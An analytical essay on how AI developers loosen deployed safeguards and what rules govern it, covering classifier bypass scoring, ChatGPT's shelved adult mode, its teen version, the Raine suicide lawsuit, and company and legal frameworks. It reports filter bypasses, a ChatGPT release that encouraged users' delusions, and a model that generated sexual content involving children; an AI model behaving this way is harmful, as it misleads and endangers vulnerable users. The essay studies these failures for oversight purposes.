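The total sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise, for instance if there is no quick fix, but cannot lower. A zero on the first question ends the scoring at CJS-0, no matter how widely the bypass works or how many people know about it. The bypass reported in June would probably have scored at or near zero, given what the weaker models could do. In September, Anthropic said that testers had found no critical-severity bypass. "Critical" is the top level, so testers could still have found a high-severity one.

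Anthropic answers that first question by comparing the model with the tools available on the day of the rating. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every vulnerability scanner detects it, so the same bypass would score zero. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, but Anthropic says "the baseline moved".

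Anthropic wrote the scale to rate bypasses, but the principle also applies to relaxing safeguards. A filter that still stops a model from finding Log4Shell inconveniences defenders without protecting anyone. A developer could reasonably remove it without showing that it was inaccurate or that attackers had lost interest.

The principle did not support the August change, though, because Anthropic maintained at the time that Fable 5 offered malicious users biological capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

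### How one company's loosening can justify the next

A moving baseline is a problem because developers help to move it. Suppose officials could score, from 0 to 100, how much help the best available AI system gives an attacker, and each company considers an increase of 5 points acceptable. The first company loosens a filter and raises the score from 20 to 25. A rival compares itself with 25 and goes to 30. After ten such steps the score is 70, although each step added only 5 points.

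Five of the eight models that Anthropic named as able to reproduce the exploit in June were its own. The comparison was still a fair way to judge what Fable 5 had added that month. But if a company may count its own earlier products as existing tools, each release makes the next one look less dangerous, even if no other company releases anything.

The baseline can also fall, as it did when attackers lost access to Fable 5 itself for nearly three weeks in June. The argument for dropping a safeguard is therefore stronger when the alternative is a published scanner, as with Log4Shell, than when it is another company's online service, which can be shut off.

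Anthropic's chief executive concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but argues that a careful company can also raise its competitors' standards, because recruits and customers favour it and competitors copy what attracts them. That may be true of practices outsiders can see, but it is less convincing for a filter's miss rate, which recruits and customers cannot compare if no company publishes it.

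Looking only at the risk one model adds also ignores the total risk from all models. If every widely available model would help with a dangerous task, one more adds little, but together they may have made the world considerably less safe. A regulator is better placed to judge the total risk than any of the competing companies that contribute to it.

### Access for vetted scientists and security staff

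Anthropic has given some professionals access to capabilities that it still blocks for the public. Scientists in its Life Sciences Verification Program can use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, with biology safeguards designed for professional research. The model's other safeguards stay on. Anthropic set up this access with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September.

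In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security teams, which can apply for the one that suits their work. All three include Anthropic's most capable models with less blocking. The company said its public models would keep conservative safeguards that block most cybersecurity work.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted researchers models with fewer restrictions for defensive work. ZURB, a design company that writes about AI products, reported that several of these researchers, all outside the United States and Europe, lost access to one level of the programme in August. OpenAI blamed a technical error and told them to verify themselves again. Both companies now assess the person instead of the request in some cases, and these assessments are sometimes wrong too. A defender who wrongly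 loses access during an attack is also a false positive, but counts of blocked questions don't include her.

Access to a model can depend as much on where a person lives as on what she does. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the company was still negotiating wider access with the government. A vaccine researcher in Nairobi would have had to use the weaker model, however good her credentials.

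Trusted access can also weaken the case for loosening the public filter. Once most professional virologists can get answers through verified accounts, the public filter mostly blocks people who have less need for the answers or whom the programme has failed to reach. A developer could extend the programme to the second group without changing the filter. If the identity checks work, this would be safer than answering everyone's virology questions.

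### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports his statement that no security incident had prompted the training delay.

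Anthropic had loosened two of Fable's filters over the summer and was now holding back newer models because its filters were not good enough. These positions are compatible, because a filter that misses one dangerous request in a hundred may be tolerable on one model and unacceptable on another that gives attackers far more help. But Amodei did not say in that passage what miss rate the standard allows or how far short the filters fall, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filters now on Fable would have met it.

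According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but it does not support the idea that investors always punish a company for holding a model back.

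Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, the kind of access to its models that employees have. These evaluators could attack the old and new versions of a filter and publish how many dangerous requests each one missed, which is evidence the August announcement lacked. As of early December, Anthropic had not set a date for ending the pause, which depended on better classifiers.

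## How OpenAI announced, delayed and shelved looser rules for adults

Anthropic published at least one figure with each change to its filters. When OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would relax ChatGPT's safeguards, it had not yet published the data behind the decision. It later shelved the most controversial part of the plan. Anthropic's filters were meant to stop users from hurting other people, while OpenAI was mainly worried that ChatGPT might worsen users' distress.

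### The announcement

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* quotes him as saying OpenAI had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He said users would be able to have ChatGPT act like a friend within weeks, and that erotica for verified adults would follow in December.

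Altman did not list the restrictions he meant. One recent measure was a routing system, which OpenAI had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). When a conversation became sensitive or emotional, the system could switch to a model designed to take more care. Some users reacted strongly, and Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time.

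OpenAI wanted to loosen the restrictions because, it said, they had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. Altman called the principle "treat adult users like adults". The principle is reasonable, because an adult who wants erotica or a chattier assistant mostly puts only herself at risk, and a company that can recognise distress when it appears has less need to restrict everybody. OpenAI later reported some evidence that targeted protection need not make everyday answers worse for users. It gave the model safety summaries to help it detect risk building up over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without them.

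But the principle works only if the company can tell who is an adult and which adults are in trouble, and an age check helps only with the first.

### The data OpenAI published two weeks later

On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how many users showed signs of distress and how often the model's answers fell short. The company based these estimates on detailed guides it had written to what distress looks like in a conversation and how the model should respond. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's.

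| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in substandard answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall according to clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated score on hard cases, previous GPT-5 and updated GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

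OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, so even 0.15 per cent of them is 1.35 million people. The categories overlap, so their figures cannot be added together.

OpenAI acknowledged several weaknesses in its measurements. Such conversations are so rare that small changes in the method can shift the estimates considerably, and a detector that catches most of them will also flag many people who are fine. Clinicians rating the same answer agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these.

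The figures have other limits as evidence for relaxing a safeguard. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so a 65 per cent fall could leave many bad answers or very few. The choice of hard cases also gives the newer model an advantage. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its new tests on emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models handled poorly. A new model with different weaknesses would score better on such a test even if it were no safer overall.

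These figures all describe the model's answers, not what happened to the people who received them. They also come from a period when OpenAI was adding protections. It had released the improved model on 3 October and was also rerouting sensitive conversations. The data are fairly good evidence that these additions helped, but they can't show what would happen once OpenAI lifted other restrictions. OpenAI could have tested that by running the October model on the same hard conversations with and without the older restrictions. Neither October document reports such a test.

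### "Prove it"

Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, gave the best-known reply. In a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he wrote that if the company believed it was ready to bring back erotica, "it should prove it".

In 2021 Adler's team discovered that a text game running on OpenAI's models kept producing sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abduction. Sometimes the AI started them, rather than the user. One analysis classed more than 30 per cent of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. OpenAI then banned erotic uses of its models. Adler says he didn't object to erotica as such, but worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, and OpenAI had no tools to manage that safely.

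Adler also had a recent reason to distrust assurances. In spring 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that encouraged users' delusions, then withdrew it. The company admitted it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He estimates that such a test would have cost less than $10 in computing power.

Adler was only partly right that OpenAI's October figures left out the historical comparisons needed to show whether things had improved. OpenAI did compare its new model's answers with those of earlier models. But it gave no earlier figures for how many users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or unhealthy attachment, so readers could not tell whether those numbers were rising or falling. Even a fall would have been hard to interpret, since distressed users might have left. Adler wanted regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that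 YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. Regular reports would at least make it harder for a company to publish only when its figures looked good.

### Why OpenAI shelved the adult mode

OpenAI missed its December launch date for erotica, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In late March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would first do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Altman had announced the feature five months earlier without waiting for such research.

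In the meantime, OpenAI's advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, and one had warned that the company might create a "sexy suicide coach", The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers retrained them on data that included it, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, and this material proved hard to filter out. Some employees questioned whether the project fitted the company's mission.

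The age check was also unreliable. OpenAI planned to estimate age from how people used ChatGPT, and The Decoder reports that the system took minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week, the system would take 12 million of them for adults.

The Next Web instead gives an error rate of about 10 per cent of users. The two figures can mean very different things. If 100 million of 900 million users are minors, a system that classified everyone as an adult would be wrong about only 11 per cent of users but would miss every minor. An overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of whether an age check protects children.

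Complaints will not reveal the problem either, because an adult whom ChatGPT treats as a teenager will complain, but a fifteen-year-old whom it treats as an adult has little reason to.

Investors may have decided the outcome. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". That is a commercial judgement, and they might have judged differently if they had expected erotica to make more money. The objections stopped a risky change, but partly because OpenAI stood to gain little from it.

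### What changed for adults, and the stricter version for teenagers

It is hard to tell which restrictions OpenAI loosened for adults. ChatGPT now has settings for style and tone, which give users some of the control over its personality that Altman had promised. But he had also said that OpenAI would relax restrictions "in most cases", and the company's main safety updates of October 2025 and February 2026 do not name any that it lifted. In the February update, OpenAI instead promised a new safeguard that lets an adult choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. Without a dated table of changes like the one the FDA recommends for a REMS, an outsider cannot connect a later rise in harm to any particular decision.

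The best-documented changes since OpenAI shelved the looser rules for adults have made ChatGPT stricter. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version for teenagers, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The model is not supposed to use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations, now including eating disorders. Adults placed in the teen version by mistake can leave it by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

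Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After the launch it reran the same prompts on similar accounts, more than 4,000 in all. Its report *ChatGPT for Teens* rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18.

Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to point users to help in more than a quarter of the cases where child psychiatrists had decided beforehand that it should. Testers also set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start only about three hours after a parent links the accounts. That delay explains some of the missing alerts, but some of the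 accounts had been linked for longer.

The age estimates also did badly. Accounts that testers had registered as belonging to 19-year-olds never moved to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers may not have used ChatGPT at the hours or in the ways that real teenagers do, and the review gives no error rate. Even so, users who say they are 13 should be easy to identify as minors.

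One feature of the teen version even seems to have made ChatGPT more permissive. It reminds students to work through their homework instead of asking for the answers. With the tutoring mode off, testers saw the reminder in 91 per cent of runs, and ChatGPT then completed the assignment every time. Before the launch, it did so about 80 per cent of the time.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so Common Sense Media could not be sure that the teen settings caused the differences. It also did not measure how often its raters agreed. But in about eleven weeks, it compared the product before and after a change, using the same prompts and standards set in advance. OpenAI could have done the same for adults before Altman's announcement.

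### The allegation that OpenAI had weakened its suicide safeguards before

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and, eight days after Altman's post, amended their claim to allege that the company had deliberately loosened its safeguards on self-harm. The family's lawyers said the amendment changed the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages (TIME, 2025).

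In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family alleges that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI allegedly told the model to give users "a space" to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", while still not encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. The family says that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that his messages about self-harm increased tenfold.

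OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the company also blamed his "misuse" of the product and said its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts.

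Replacing a refusal may not have been a mistake, even if the family is right about the dates and the wording. A person in crisis who gets only "I can't answer that" may stop asking anyone for help. Whether the new instructions were safer depends on how the model behaved over long conversations, and the two sides' figures do not settle this. Adam's messages might have increased because of the change or because he was becoming more ill. A count of 100 referrals shows how often the model suggested he get help, but not whether the suggestions had any effect. OpenAI could learn more from its logs by comparing many users' conversations about self-harm before and after each change.

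The courts have not yet decided whether the allegation is true. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December, 33 were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, since OpenAI argues that the stricter law on defective products does not cover services. Eight state attorneys general also filed their own suits against the company in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

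### The evidence that would have answered the critics

Adler's demand for proof was fair, and OpenAI could have met much of it. It needed to show how often users came to harm before and after a change, not just how often the model gave a poor answer. A chatbot company cannot see most of what happens to its users, but it could survey those who consent, or let independent researchers link their accounts to health records. It could also track how many users' conversations moved from low mood to suicidal planning. To keep the figures comparable, it would have to run the same detector on the old and new logs, even if it had since built a better one. OpenAI could then apply a non-inferiority test to the two sets of figures.

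OpenAI would also need separate results for vulnerable users, as the varenicline trial had. If a friendlier chatbot pleased 99.85 per cent of users and badly hurt the other 0.15 per cent, the average satisfaction score would hardly change. OpenAI could not ethically test the effects of erotica on suicidal people, but it could have clinicians play distressed users in long conversations with the old and new versions, without telling the graders which was which. If those results were good, it could try the change with adult volunteers whose condition was stable.

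OpenAI needed to publish how often its age check classed minors as adults and adults as minors, for each group of users. An average error rate of 12 per cent for minors could mean that the system misses 4 per cent of 13-year-olds and 20 per cent of 17-year-olds, or the reverse, which would be much worse. The rates may also differ by country, language and how long someone has used ChatGPT. Adults wrongly classed as minors may be unable to leave the teen version if they have no identity document or do not want to hand one over.

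## What current AI rules require before a safeguard is weakened

OpenAI did not need permission to announce looser rules for adults in 2025, and no AI law then in force required it to show its evidence first. More rules apply now, but most of them concern the release of a new model, so they usually don't apply when a company loosens a safeguard on a model already in use.

The rules also concentrate on catastrophes. California's SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's own framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both cover a biology filter, but probably not a change to how ChatGPT answers a distressed adult, however many users it affects.

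### Anthropic's promise and its baseline

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy's table of planned protections covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but has no row for cyberattacks. The policy may therefore not apply to the September loosening of Fable's cybersecurity filter.

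For biology, Anthropic promises "equally or more robust measures over time", but this still leaves it room to narrow its filters. The minimum it names for them is its initial Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025. The filter it put on Fable 5 in June 2026 covered far more questions, so Anthropic could narrow it a long way without going below the minimum. "Robust" is also an awkward measure here, because a filter can resist attempts to trick it very well while covering a short list of topics.

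According to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The fuller commitment covers the protections that Anthropic describes in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic must either keep to these descriptions or track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It also "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

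Anthropic therefore has to consider the effect of a change, but the policy sets no test and no maximum increase in risk. It is also unclear who must agree beforehand. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, approves "relevant" deployment decisions, which may or may not include narrowing a filter. The chief executive and this officer approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors.

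Disclosure can come months after a change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and seems to cover the company's models as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on 7 August, so the policy allowed it to wait until the next report, as late as February 2027, to explain that change. The company announced the change the same day, though the policy did not require it to.

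Anthropic has stricter rules for changing the policy than for changing a classifier. The board must approve any amendment after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text and a record of the differences by the day it takes effect. When Anthropic decided in May 2025 that its security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, it recorded the exception and its reasons in the changelog, where readers can find and dispute them. The policy does not require a similar record for each change to a classifier.

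The policy also permits exemptions for trusted users. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic said it would assess how trustworthy potential partners were and how beneficial their work was, and would count this vetting as making up for looser safeguards. Those criteria are sensible, but the plan set no target for how often the vetting should catch an impostor.

### When an outsider must look

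Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review, but loosening a safeguard does not trigger one.

"Highly capable" refers to a threshold for automated AI research, which includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met this threshold. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. The duty to obtain a review depends on the models in the report, so the filing alone may not have triggered that duty.

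When a review is required, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can criticise the company's reasoning and its choice of what to withhold. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests what an outside review could add. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that information had been removed. The same arrangement would suit a review of a filter, where some details would help attackers. But METR's review concerned automated research, and a favourable opinion on that is not evidence about a biology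 classifier.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, appears to still be in force. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version. But OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version on 1 September, when it declared in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the highest risk level for cybersecurity.

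Under the framework, OpenAI staff write one report on what a model can do and another on whether its safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI must repeat this process when it changes how it offers an existing model so much that the old reports no longer reasonably apply. The framework's examples include releasing the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy.

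Removing the biology classifier from a dangerous model would surely qualify, but a smaller change might not. If OpenAI reduced the number of requests the classifier blocks by a fifth, and then by another fifth three months later, it could decide each time that the old report still applied. The framework has no equivalent of the REMS table of past changes.

OpenAI added further commitments in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes protections for research, staff use and public release, with safety cases and a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A model that loses a safeguard after release does not move to a new stage, so these reviews do not obviously apply. The company's more detailed guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, concern training runs and describe full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI now has a clearer written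 procedure for continuing to train a model than for relaxing the filters on one already in public use.

Google DeepMind also relies on safety cases. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Under the second version, from February 2025, an internal body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. After release, the company would revise the case as attack tests and its understanding of the threats changed.

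That process could handle a relaxation well, because removing a safeguard would undermine part of the safety case, giving the company a reason to reopen it. But the company decides whether the revised case is good enough, and Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

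### Weaker safeguards because a rival has none

OpenAI is the most explicit that it may relax its requirements in response to a competitor. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it reserved the right to adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

Before using the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, a condition The Decoder noted when the framework came out, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

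The last condition may not require much. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 95 of 100 expert attacks and a rival's stops 20. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 30 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent that, and OpenAI would assess that risk with the rival's model already available. If the rival later repaired its filter, OpenAI's model might become the easiest to misuse, and the clause does not explicitly require OpenAI to tighten its filter again.

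Anthropic gained similar flexibility in a different way. It promised in the first version of its policy to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine the pace of AI development.

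Anthropic may now argue that its models add little to risks that other companies already impose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare competitors' protections and acknowledge risks that are high in absolute terms. This guards against the moving baseline better than OpenAI's clause does, because the argument has to include the total risk. But the board and the trust are both part of Anthropic's own governance.

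### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must comply another way.

A company that signs the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If the explanation relies on a classifier that stops 98 per cent of expert attacks, a drop to 80 per cent would presumably be one such condition. No company framework requires the company to state these conditions as directly.

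The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation in it. If the update is due to a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new report and the full risk assessment behind it before making the change available. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. Each update includes a log of what changed and why.

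A company that wants to drop an important safeguard therefore has to do the analysis first, which makes the code the strongest of the AI rules now in force on this point. But it may have a gap. Many filters run separately from the model, so a company might argue that narrowing one does not change "the model". It would still have to update the report if the change undermined the report's reasoning, but perhaps only within a reasonable time afterwards. The rule's purpose supports the stricter reading, that narrowing a filter counts as changing the model, because a weaker filter can help an attacker whether or not it is part of the model.

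The code also requires monitoring after release. Companies must give enough independent evaluators access to their most capable models and to the versions of those models with the fewest safeguards, so that evaluators can attack both and compare the results.

No European official has to approve the change. The AI Office receives the updated report. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines, demand more protections, or demand that a model be withdrawn. The public may see only a summary of the report, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

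### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose, and the document also summarises the company's procedures under the European code. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

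The deadline starts when the written framework changes. A company that promises to use "appropriate classifiers" can loosen one without changing the framework. If it had promised to block a specific class of requests, it would have to amend the framework or break it to let those requests through. The law therefore constrains companies more when their promises are precise, which gives them a reason to write vague ones.

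Developers must also publish a report before releasing a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. They must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law does not settle whether removing a filter counts as a substantial modification when the underlying model stays the same.

California's SB 53 may not make every promise in a company's safety policy enforceable. Anthropic handles its obligations under the law in separate documents, so a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be part of the framework the law requires it to follow. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

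New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that test could have been used to judge whether a safeguard could be relaxed. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced the original bill with a law much closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither state requires a regulator to approve the loosening of a safeguard.

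### What a company tells its customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including about safety. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

Relaxing a safeguard without disclosing it can therefore create a legal problem. If a company advertises that its chatbot never discusses suicide methods with children, then loosens the filter and leaves the advertisement up, the claim becomes false. The requirement to have a reasonable basis for claims could also apply when a company says it has solved a safety problem and can therefore relax its restrictions.

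The FTC has already applied these rules to an automated safety product. In 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. According to the complaint, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing at school. When staff raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to about 50%. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims, and some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts.

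The FTC's power over deception depends on what a company says, so it does not cover a developer that truthfully announces a dangerous change. The agency can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It would normally act after an injury had occurred or become likely, and it has no procedure for approving changes in advance.

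### Proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would go further, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the newsletter Transformer, reports that all three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to stop dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most like drug regulation because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. That would help here only if a company needed a second approval to remove a safeguard that the first approval relied on. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they might learn of a change before customers did, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to judge a relaxed safeguard against.

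### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's rule for medical devices

The closest rule for changing a deployed AI system comes from medicine. Software that reads scans or warns that a patient is getting worse can count as a medical device, and a significant change to it would ordinarily need a new FDA review. Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

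In its guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks the manufacturer to first list the specific changes it expects to make. The manufacturer then explains how it will make and test each change, including what data it will use, what result the new version must achieve and how it will inform users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of every change, both alone and in combination with the others. The FDA therefore asks about combined effects in advance. The Fifth Circuit faulted how the agency handled combined effects in its decisions on mifepristone.

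Suppose a hospital monitor warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating. It catches 90 per cent of emergencies but gives so many false alarms that nurses have begun to ignore it. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the software to give fewer alarms, as long as a test on 1,000 new emergencies rules out a detection rate below 88 per cent.

This is a non-inferiority test, so a retrained version would pass if it caught 910 of the 1,000 but fail if it caught 890, because its true rate could then plausibly be as low as 87 per cent. If the version fails, the manufacturer has to keep the old one or try again. Switching off the alarms for a whole group of patients would fall outside the plan and probably need a new review.

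Under a plan agreed with the FDA, a manufacturer cannot lower the required detection rate after a disappointing test without going back to the agency. A biology classifier involves much the same trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. With a similar plan, its developer could correct obvious mistakes within days, and an outsider would have agreed to the limits before anyone knew the results.

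The method would need some changes for misuse. Attackers adapt, so a fixed test set of harmful requests would go out of date much sooner than a set of hospital emergencies, and a developer could train its classifier to pass that test. The plan would have to specify fresh attacks by people who had not helped build the filter. A regulator or another independent body would also have to approve the plan, and none currently has that role for general AI models.

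### The rules compared

The table covers only what each set of rules requires when a company loosens a safeguard on a product already in use.

| Rules | Evidence required | Prior approval | Outside review | Public notice | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMS | Adequate rationale, with no fixed standard of proof | FDA, for any major change | FDA staff; sometimes an advisory committee | FDA letter and the modified programme | Scheduled assessments, unless the FDA ends them or the programme |
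| Anthropic's policy | "Strong attempt" to avoid significantly more risk; no set test | None clearly required for a filter change | Only for some Risk Reports, or at the trust's request | Generally in a later Risk Report | Attack tests, bug bounties and threat intelligence |
| OpenAI's framework | New safeguards report if the old one no longer applies | Company leadership, if a new report is due | At the company's discretion | Explicit duty when it relaxes requirements because of a rival | Internal review of new evidence |
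| Google DeepMind's framework | Revised safety case | Internal body, before general release | Where required or appropriate | No specific duty for a filter change | Attack tests and threat reviews |
| EU code of practice | New risk assessment if the change undermines the old one | None from a regulator; assessment first if the model changes | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Summary where necessary; fuller report to the AI Office | Continuous monitoring; serious incidents reported to the AI Office |
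| SB 53 | Whatever the company's framework promises | None | As the framework describes | New framework and reasons within 30 days, if the framework changes | Incident reports, usually within 15 days |
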